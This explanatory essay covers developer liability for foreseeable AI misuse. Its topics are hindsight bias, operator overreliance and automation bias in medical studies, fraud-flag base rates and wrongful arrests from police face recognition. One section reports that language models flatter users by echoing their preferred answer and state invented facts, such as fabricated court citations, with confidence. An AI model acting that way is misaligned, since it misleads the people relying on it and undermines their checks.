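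In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or to estimate what uninformed people had answered. Both groups overestimated what someone could have known beforehand. The second group's task, estimating what other people knew, is close to a juror's. AHRQ's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary from the US healthcare research agency, calls this effect "creeping determinism", the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.

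Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues found the bias again in 2021 with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment had low replicability.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran an experiment that was closer to a trial. Participants watched a slide show about whether a city should pay someone to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. One group had to decide before the winter. A second group heard the same expert testimony, but watched lawyers argue about the city's liability after the bridge had been destroyed. A third group watched the same trial, but at the end a judge warned them how hard it is to judge how likely an event was once it has happened.

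Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of those deciding in advance wanted the city to hire someone, while 56.9% of those judging afterwards thought it should have. The judge's warning made no significant difference. Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) reports more promising results from a pre-jury instruction, so instructions may still help even though one warning at the end of a trial failed.

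Revising a risk estimate after an accident can be reasonable rather than biased. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be real evidence of how risky a decision was, and that courts are inconsistent about whether to consider it. Suppose a developer thinks the yearly chance of a wrongful refusal at an office is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages 10.5%. If a refusal occurs in the first year, the higher figure becomes twenty times as probable as the lower one, and the estimate should rise to about 19%. The developer did not have this evidence before the refusal, so a juror who thinks the developer should have started with the revised figure is making Fischhoff's error.

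Hindsight can bias reviewers against operators as well as developers. A reviewer who knows that the doctor's letter was missing will think it obvious that the caseworker should have opened that file, although it looked like hundreds of others whose summaries were complete. Reviewers could reduce this bias by asking a colleague to assess the design and the working routine before telling them what went wrong. A dated, pre-release list of the misuses the developer considered would also help, because hindsight could not have influenced it.

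### Does a general-purpose model make every misuse foreseeable?

Some misuse of the benefits tool is hard to predict, but the tool does only one job. A general-purpose model seems to raise a more serious problem, which can be set out as an argument:

1. A general-purpose model can perform an enormous range of tasks, and hundreds of millions of people use it.
2. With so many users, somebody will try almost every misuse of which the model is capable, and the developer knows this.
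3. If a developer knows that somebody will misuse a model in some way, that misuse is foreseeable.
4. A developer has a duty to prevent every foreseeable misuse.
5. The developer therefore has a duty to prevent almost every possible misuse, which nobody could fulfil.

The claim about numbers is hard to deny, since a habit that one person in ten million has will still occur about thirty times among 300 million users. But a designer can know that people will do strange things without knowing which ones, so the third premise depends on describing the event very broadly. The premise also fits badly with the idea of predictable human behaviour, which concerns patterns that a designer can recognise. Thirty people scattered around the world may not form such a pattern, though a developer should still pay attention if their behaviour could kill somebody.

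Foreseeable misuse is by definition use that the developer did not intend, so denying that it intended any particular use is little help to a developer accused of allowing such misuse. The distinction between intending a use and making it possible does matter when regulators classify a system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out a reading of the AI Act that draws this distinction and under which most responsibilities should shift to the deployer. Regulators might reply that a developer who includes a high-risk use in its acceptable-use policy has acknowledged it as a function of the system.

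The better reply is to reject the fourth premise. Foreseeability obliges a developer to consider a misuse, but what it must then do depends on what is reasonable. For example, ISO/IEC Guide 51 requires drafters to consider foreseeable misuse, but the aim is a level of risk that is tolerable given society's values, what is achievable and the cost. Abungu also stresses that a duty of care does not establish liability, because the developer can still show that it designed, tested and deployed its system with reasonable care.

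Suppose a caseworker whose office has no summarising tool pastes a file into a general-purpose chatbot and refuses a claim based on its summary. Both the laboratory behind the chatbot and the developer of a summarising tool for benefits offices could foresee this kind of reliance. The laboratory might reasonably have to make the chatbot report any pages it could not read. The developer can reasonably do much more, because it knows that its customers decide claims and it controls the screen on which they do so.

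This reply shows that the duty has limits, but it leaves developers unsure where they are. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants had to judge reasonableness too, and many more of them demanded the precaution when they knew about the accident. A developer may also spend heavily to defend a case it eventually wins. Abungu thinks the fear of discouraging innovation is overstated, partly because the proposal covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous agents. That reason would not apply if the same broad test covered every chatbot and every financial loss.

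Developers could not fulfil even a duty to consider misuse if they had to examine every case separately, but they can group misuses that share a remedy. For example, they do not need to imagine every profession whose members might trust an incomplete summary, because a chatbot that flags the pages it has not read would help a lawyer or an accountant as much as a caseworker.

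## Overreliance on AI output

An operator overrelies on an AI system when they accept a wrong output although they could have found the error, as when a caseworker, lawyer or accountant acts on an incomplete summary without opening the source. Underreliance is rejecting an output that was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

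### Complacency and automation bias

Reliance is behaviour, so asking people how much they trust a system does not measure it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on systems to save time or lighten their workload. The caseworkers in the benefits office might tell a researcher that they distrust the summaries, yet still use them to decide claims because the queue is long.

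Psychologists distinguish complacency from automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with worse performance as a result. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes automation bias as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. A caseworker who relies on an AI summary without ever opening the file is complacent, while one who reads the doctor's letter in the file and still refuses the claim because the summary mentions no illness shows automation bias.

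Some writers use "automation bias" for two different failures. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call it weak when operators do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Moving the source file from four clicks away to one might help a caseworker who would otherwise not check it, but is unlikely to help one who already has the file open and still follows the system.

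A system can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The benefits tool fails in a similar way when it leaves out a letter, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

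### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and underreliance as the share of correct outputs that they reject. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain a serious omission. If caseworkers accept six of those and reject nine of the 90 sound ones, their overreliance is 60% and their underreliance is 10%. An evaluation should include both figures, because an office could reduce overreliance to zero by ignoring the tool.

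The first figure can also include errors that people would have made without the system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but only some of the doctors could see them. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. The assistant therefore accounts for about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance in such a small study. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with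 62.3% for those who could not. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

A newer pair of measures, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, deals with this problem by having people answer before they see the advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
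- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Ideally, both would be 100%. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are excluded because they can't show who influenced whom.

Answering before seeing the advice may itself change how people treat it. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used this procedure, and 20 recruited mainly lay people or crowd workers. In the benefits office, a caseworker reads the summary before forming any opinion of the claim, so laboratory figures may understate overreliance in offices like this one.

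### Why people check less as systems improve

The number of errors that reach claimants depends on the tool and on the people who check it:

residual error rate = system's error rate × share of errors that operators miss

The table applies this to 10,000 case files. The catch rates are invented.

| System's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors left in 10,000 files | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
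| 5% | 80% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 160 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 20% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 20 | 0.2% |

If the developer reduces the error rate from 5% to 1% and the caseworkers still catch 80% of errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the caseworkers check less and catch only 20% of errors, the share falls only to 0.8%. If the developer reduces the error rate only to 2% and checking drops by the same amount, the share rises to 1.6%, leaving claimants worse off than they were with the original tool.

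There are good reasons to expect some such drop. A caseworker who handles forty summaries a day meets about two faulty ones a day at a 5% error rate, but only two a week at 1%. Most checks then find nothing, so the next one seems like a waste of time. Research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, although they still detected fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents that write code, several participants checked later tasks more carefully after learning of an error, but the effect appeared short-lived. Participants also checked less when time was short or the code was too long to inspect efficiently.

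People tend to miss rare things even when they keep looking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and concludes that verifying very accurate output can cost more than verifying poor output. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

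People can check AI output less without being careless. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out a formal model in which workers judge a system's error rate correctly and still check less as it falls. Suppose that every two minutes of checking finds half the remaining errors, and that a caseworker thinks it worthwhile to keep checking a summary only while the chance that it still contains an error is above 1%. The caseworker will check for about four minutes and 40 seconds if the tool makes errors in 5% of summaries, but for only two minutes if it makes errors in 2%. In both cases 1% of the summaries still contain an error afterwards, so the better tool saves time without making claimants any safer. Once the tool's error rate falls below 1%, the caseworker no longer checks at all, and claimants get the full benefit of any further improvement.

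Making AI output easier to check lowers the error rate at which further checking stops being worthwhile, because each minute of checking finds more errors. *Counting the Bandages* therefore predicts that source links and tests will reduce the number of errors reviewers miss, while greater accuracy will mainly save time. The paper tests its predictions about checking time and excessive trust on AI reviewers, so its model remains a hypothesis for caseworkers.

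### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, measured how faulty AI advice affected doctors trained to use AI. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

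Doctors who saw AI advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw only unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on each case that contained one.

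The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Sánchez adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. The AI advice contained errors in half of each doctor's cases, far more than a good model would make, but doctors who rarely see errors may be less suspicious of each one.

Experience gives some protection against overreliance. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.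 The readings had no consequences for patients, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary readiness to take advice when unsure. Wrong advice doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

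Several of the medical studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. Their figures for what the AI can do are out of date, but their findings about how people respond to a wrong answer probably still hold.

### What happens to the operator's own skill

Human checks on AI output depend on the checker's skill, which may decline without practice. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI for finding polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

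A Norwegian trial did not find the same deskilling effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant for either group.

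The Norwegian trial has the advantage of being larger and prospective, but its results are still compatible with a modest loss of skill. The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI during a period when their centres used it routinely, so they may have become used to waiting for its prompts, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

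The definition of overreliance requires that the operator could have found the error. It makes more sense to apply this test to a competent person in that job than to the individual operator, whose skills may have decayed. Otherwise, no operator who had lost enough skill would count as overreliant, and an office would count as less overreliant if its staff forgot how to read a medical file.

### Interface measures and what they cost

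One way developers can encourage checking is to ask for the operator's own answer before displaying the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, against 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

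This result is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so there were few wrong answers for an independent opinion to guard against. The study also found an unexpected flaw in the design. When the doctor answered first, the AI read that answer before giving its supposedly independent view. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A developer can avoid this by having the model give its answer before it sees the operator's.

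Answering first takes effort, and six of the 43 doctors assigned to do so did not follow the procedure for every case, while everyone in the other group did. Answering first may also make people cling to their initial answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 dermatology doctors, participants always answered first. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer more than a third of the time.

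That study's main subject was source links. Its assistant, CORA, answered dermatology questions and displayed passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the links influenced them in both directions:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
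|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: share who switched | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: share who kept their answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Doctors overrelied on CORA more when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, and underrelied on it more when no source seemed to support a right one. The second row rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supporting sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may simply have been harder. The doctors were right to treat support as evidence, since CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most of the doctors rating them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the others. Source links are worth having, but they don't protect against errors when a genuine, relevant passage is misread. In the benefits tool, they also wouldn't reveal the missing letter, because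 a summary can't link to what it leaves out. A list of every document in the file, with the unused ones marked, would be better for catching such omissions.

Designers can have a system express uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but the one study of this that Raees and Papangelis list found no effect on appropriate reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues report that uncertainty indicators do influence how far people rely on a system, and that they are harder to compute reliably for language models than for older predictive models. Operators are less likely to check a wrong answer marked as high confidence, and if sound answers are marked as doubtful, they may rely on the tool too little or learn to ignore the indicator. A plain statement that the tool could not read pages 40 to 46 is more useful than a percentage, because the caseworker knows where to look.

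Explanations of AI output have a mixed record. In Raees and Papangelis's table of interventions, explanations by example or by the features that influenced an output had no effect, while deductive explanations had a positive one. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2026) conclude from a review that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions. The format also matters. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who received a model's standard output or a list of possible diagnoses did not score significantly better than doctors without AI.

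A similar problem arises with AI agents, which may take dozens of steps before anyone reviews the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. People shown a long display of every step missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. Measuring only speed and satisfaction would therefore have made the redesign look more successful than it was.

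Added friction has better support. Raees and Papangelis list measures that improved appropriate reliance, including offering a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer. Romeo and Conti find that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines" to interrupt easy agreement. But friction also slows people down when the output is correct, and people who see the same interruption forty times a day learn to click past it. It is probably best kept for files where the caseworker has something specific to check, such as a refusal in a case whose summary cites no medical evidence.

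### Flattering and overconfident answers

The measures above try to correct the operator, but the model's style can also cause overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and how citations and neat formatting make the models look like experts. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers could have looked up each case, but a made-up citation looks exactly like a real one, and its format suggests that somebody has already checked it.

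Models also tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. Suppose a caseworker types, "This claimant doesn't qualify, does she?" and the tool replies that she does not. The caseworker now seems to have two opinions in favour of refusal, although the second may only repeat the first. The overlap that Everett and colleagues found may be a mild version of this effect.

A developer who has trained a model to sound certain or agreeable can hardly blame its customers for all of the resulting overreliance. This case fits ISO/IEC's 1990 wording, under which a product's design may induce misuse. The developer can test the model by asking the same question with and without a hint of the user's preferred answer. It can also keep a caseworker's provisional decision out of the model's input. The trials with doctors did not vary the tone of the advice, so it is unknown how much of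 the harm came from tone and how much from content.

### When it is reasonable to defer

All this assumes that people should check the system's output. Someone might object that operators who know the system is more accurate than they are should accept its output, as most people accept a calculator's. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, provides respectable evidence for this. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

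Counts from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of the study's 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who used it ended up right in 608. The doctors avoided 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. With such a system, a sensible policy will include some individual cases of overreliance, and a measure that counts only accepted errors will miss this. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard, which compares people's decisions both with the best possible combination of human and AI judgment and with what either would achieve alone.

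A human check reduces errors only if the operator corrects more outputs than they spoil. This requires *e* × *c* to be greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct outputs that the operator spoils. With a 5% error rate and 80% of errors corrected, the operator can spoil up to 4.2% of the correct outputs before the check adds more errors than it removes. With a 1% error rate and 20% of errors corrected, the limit is about 0.2%, or one correct output in 500. The residual-error table assumed that caseworkers never overturn a correct summary, so it omitted the errors they introduce.

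Deferring is therefore reasonable if the operator has good evidence that the system is more accurate on cases like the one at hand, knows nothing that the system doesn't, and can't easily tell its good outputs from its bad ones. CORA's doctors roughly met these conditions, since they answered exam-style questions from the same text as the system. Some of those questions may also have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its measured accuracy. A caseworker is in a different position, because they can check the file for what the summary left out and can phone the claimant.

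Operators seldom have the evidence they need to judge whether to rely on a system. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Deferring to a system because of its reputation is risky unless someone has tested it on the operator's own cases.

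People and AI can work well together when a reviewer can check the AI's output quickly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and had 44% less reading work. Sánchez suggests that the AI helped because a radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This remains a hypothesis. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

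A developer that counts human review among its safeguards should therefore measure how well people perform alone, how well the system performs alone, and how well they perform together. If review adds nothing on average, it may still be worth keeping for cases where people know more, or to catch a fault that would otherwise affect every office at once, such as a new form that the tool misreads. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators also have a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high, which is another reason to keep review. That reason doesn't apply when caseworkers approve forty summaries a day without opening a file, because they aren't judging the cases.

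## Use outside the intended scope

A caseworker who trusts an incomplete summary is still using the benefits tool for its intended purpose, but the manager who searches the same summaries for fraud suspects is not. Overreliance usually grows out of individual habits, whereas out-of-scope deployment is often an organisation's deliberate choice, and sometimes a sensible one. But the developer has not tested the system for the new use, so neither the developer nor the organisation knows how well it will work.

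### New tasks, populations and settings, and slow drift

The manager changed the tool's task. An office changes the population if it takes a tool tested on adults' claims and runs it on claims for disabled children. It changes the setting if caseworkers take the tool on home visits, where they read the summary on a phone and can't open the file. Drivers also changed the setting when they used Tesla's Autopilot on roads outside its design domain.

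Drift from advice to decision is harder to spot, because it may happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose a team leader lets caseworkers refuse very small claims on the summary alone, to clear a backlog. The backlog persists, the limit gradually rises, and after a year caseworkers decide most claims this way. Drift often grows out of overreliance, in which a caseworker accepts a particular wrong summary. But drift changes how the office uses every summary, including the correct ones, and it can continue for months before a wrong one does any damage.

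These changes leave different traces. A new population shows up in the files people give the tool, and a new task often shows up in how they search. With drift, the files and searches look the same as before, but the developer might notice that caseworkers now decide claims two minutes after opening a summary, if it can see when they decide.

### Why good test results don't carry over

Suppose the firm behind the benefits tool sells a second product, which flags probable fraud in files that caseworkers have already referred to investigators. In tests it flags 90% of the fraudulent files and 5% of the rest. About 30% of referred files are fraudulent. The manager likes the results and runs the product on every claim in the office. Only 1% of those claims are fraudulent.

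| Per 10,000 files | Referred files | All files |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent files | 3,000 | 100 |
| Honest files | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Fraudulent files flagged | 2,700 | 90 |
| Honest files flagged | 350 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are false | 11% | 85% |

The product is no worse at telling fraudulent files from honest ones, but most of its flags are now false because there are so many more honest people to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of files that are fraudulent (the base rate), *s* the share of those that the product flags, and *f* the share of honest files it flags, then:

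share of flags that are correct = *p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With these error rates, half the flags are false once the base rate falls to about 5.3%. Investigators who have learned from referred files that flags are nearly always right will probably keep trusting them as much as before.

The calculation also favors the manager, because it assumes that the error rates stay the same in the wider group. Ordinary files may contain things that are rare in referred files, such as a long gap for childcare. If the product flagged 10% of honest people in the wider group, 92% of its flags would be false. The developer tested the product only on referred files, so it can't say whether this would happen.

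### Arrests based on a face-recognition match

Police face-recognition software has a similar problem. In a brief for the defence, *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2026), the civil-liberties group ACLU explains that the software turns a photograph of an unknown suspect into a numerical template, compares it with templates of known people, and lists the most similar faces in order. The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots. If one stranger in 100,000 looked similar enough to make the list, a search would produce two or three innocent candidates on average. If the culprit had never been arrested there, every candidate would be innocent.

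Vendors and police forces therefore describe a match as a lead for detectives to investigate. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined what detectives did with those leads. Its reporters identified 75 American police departments that use the software. Forty of them shared records, but only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The 23 are not a random sample, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty, but the practice was common enough for a vendor to expect it.

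The newspaper's main case began with an assault on a security guard at a railway platform near St. Louis in December 2020. After months without progress, detective Matthew Shute uploaded a still from a blurry video, showing a hooded man with a surgical mask over part of his face. The program's manual calls for a high-quality image, but the program accepted this one and returned several names, including that of Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent link to the scene. The city's policy warned officers not to base any decision on a match alone.

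Detectives then showed photographs of six men to the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to someone other than Gatlin, then chose Gatlin after a detective asked him to imagine the men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. When Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute in court whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, Shute said it was not.

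A photo line-up does very little to corroborate a face-recognition match. The software picks people who resemble the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick the same person even if the software is wrong. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way. A rule that merely requires "additional evidence" can therefore fail even when officers follow it. Under a legal settlement, Detroit's police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law.

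The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By April 2026, Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, had listed 14. They include the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota. Ratanpal (2026) describes her lawsuit in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. They also include the arrest of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, over an incident in Jacksonville Beach, at the other end of the state. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the warrant application left out a licence-plate search indicating that his cars had not been in the area.

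A more recent ruling concerns Florence, Kentucky, where The Washington Post had already found four arrests without independent corroboration. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges that the department's own policy treats face recognition matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has decided only that the lawsuit can continue.

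Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police, who must be trusted to use the software properly. The evidence largely supports this view, since checking an alibi or a set of fingerprints would have cleared most of these people. But the program's design is also at fault, because it encourages misuse by accepting a half-covered face and offering names anyway.

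The written warnings also tended to disappear as results passed from one person to another. In the Ohio case, every page of results from the vendor Clearview AI carried a warning to treat them as leads and verify them independently. According to the ACLU's brief, the detective then told a judge that police had "received an identification", without mentioning face recognition. In a Maryland case that Yu and Wessler describe, someone on an email list for investigators ran a bank's photograph through face-recognition software and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams. The bank told police in two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as her. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail. The officers who applied for those warrants could not have seen a warning on the original search screen.

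### General chatbots used for clinical decisions

The problem is less clear-cut in hospitals and clinics. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, publishes an annual list of the ten most significant hazards in health technology. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announces the 2026 list, in which ECRI ranks chatbot misuse first, ahead of sudden system outages and counterfeit medical products. ECRI objects that clinicians, other staff and patients increasingly use products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for healthcare, although nobody has validated them for that purpose and regulators don't treat them as medical devices.

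In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot about the return electrode used in electrosurgery, a pad that carries current safely out of the patient's body. The chatbot approved placing it over the shoulder blade, which could have burned the patient. ECRI also reports that chatbots have given wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. Newer models have replaced many of the chatbots ECRI could have tested, so these errors may be gone. But it is still hard for a hospital to know which errors remain, because it can't infer from a model's good exam results how the model will answer a nurse's question about one make of electrode.

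ECRI's ranking of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026 is weak evidence of how much harm they do. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI chooses the hazards it considers most urgent, which may not be the most frequent or severe. ECRI's announcement gives no count of clinicians who act on chatbot answers or of patients injured as a result. It cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, but most of them are presumably not treating anyone.

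Clinicians are also less clearly misusing the product than the police were. A police force with a written rule against arresting people on a match knows when it has broken the rule. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about a drug interaction may find a disclaimer in the terms of use but get a helpful, confident answer, and could reasonably think the answer a better guide to what the product is for. ECRI excluded specialised products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence from its tests. A developer that offers a specialised product has good reason to direct clinicians to it from the general one, but the existence of such products also makes it harder for a developer to argue that it did not foresee health questions.

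ECRI advises users to check answers with a knowledgeable source, and health systems to train clinicians and audit the tools. This advice is reasonable but leaves nearly all the work to the operators. A developer could do some of that work by having the chatbot ask which device the nurse is using and point to the manufacturer's instructions.

### Ways of keeping a system within its scope

Developers can try to keep customers within a system's intended scope in five main ways. One is licensing, where the developer approves a customer, and perhaps a stated purpose, before giving access. Another is gating, where the developer builds the limit into the product.

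| Means | What it can detect or prevent | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Detect nothing; prevent misuse only by people who read and follow them | Cheap; easily lost when output is passed on |
| Contract terms and usage policies | Detect nothing alone, but let the developer cut off a customer it catches | Legal work and lost sales; the staff using the system may never see them |
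| Licensing | Screens out unsuitable customers and openly unsuitable purposes | Delays and paperwork; misses later drift |
| Technical gating | Prevents uses that the software can recognise | Engineering work; blocks some legitimate use |
| Monitoring | Reveals unusual patterns after they begin | Staff time and loss of privacy; can't see what happens outside the system |

The best choice depends on whether the software can detect the misuse. A face-recognition program can measure the quality of an image, so it could have rejected the still that led to Gatlin. Rejecting poor images would lose some useful leads, and some detectives would sharpen the picture until the program accepted it. The program can't detect whether the detective went on to check an alibi. It could require an officer to record other evidence before exporting a name, but an officer in a hurry could fill in the field without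 having any.

Licensing would have done little in these cases, because vendors make the software for police departments. It works better when the main risk comes from who uses the system. OpenEvidence, for instance, admits only physicians, which keeps out patients but can't stop a physician from using it carelessly.

Monitoring works only if someone keeps records. The Washington Post found that few departments log their use of face recognition, and that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police to disclose it. A vendor could count searches, but it would need the police to say which ones ended in an arrest. Where the developer depends on the police for that information, a rule for the people who receive the output may achieve more than anything the developer can build. For example, if police had to tell a judge that an identification came from software, the judge could ask what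 other evidence they have, whichever program they used.

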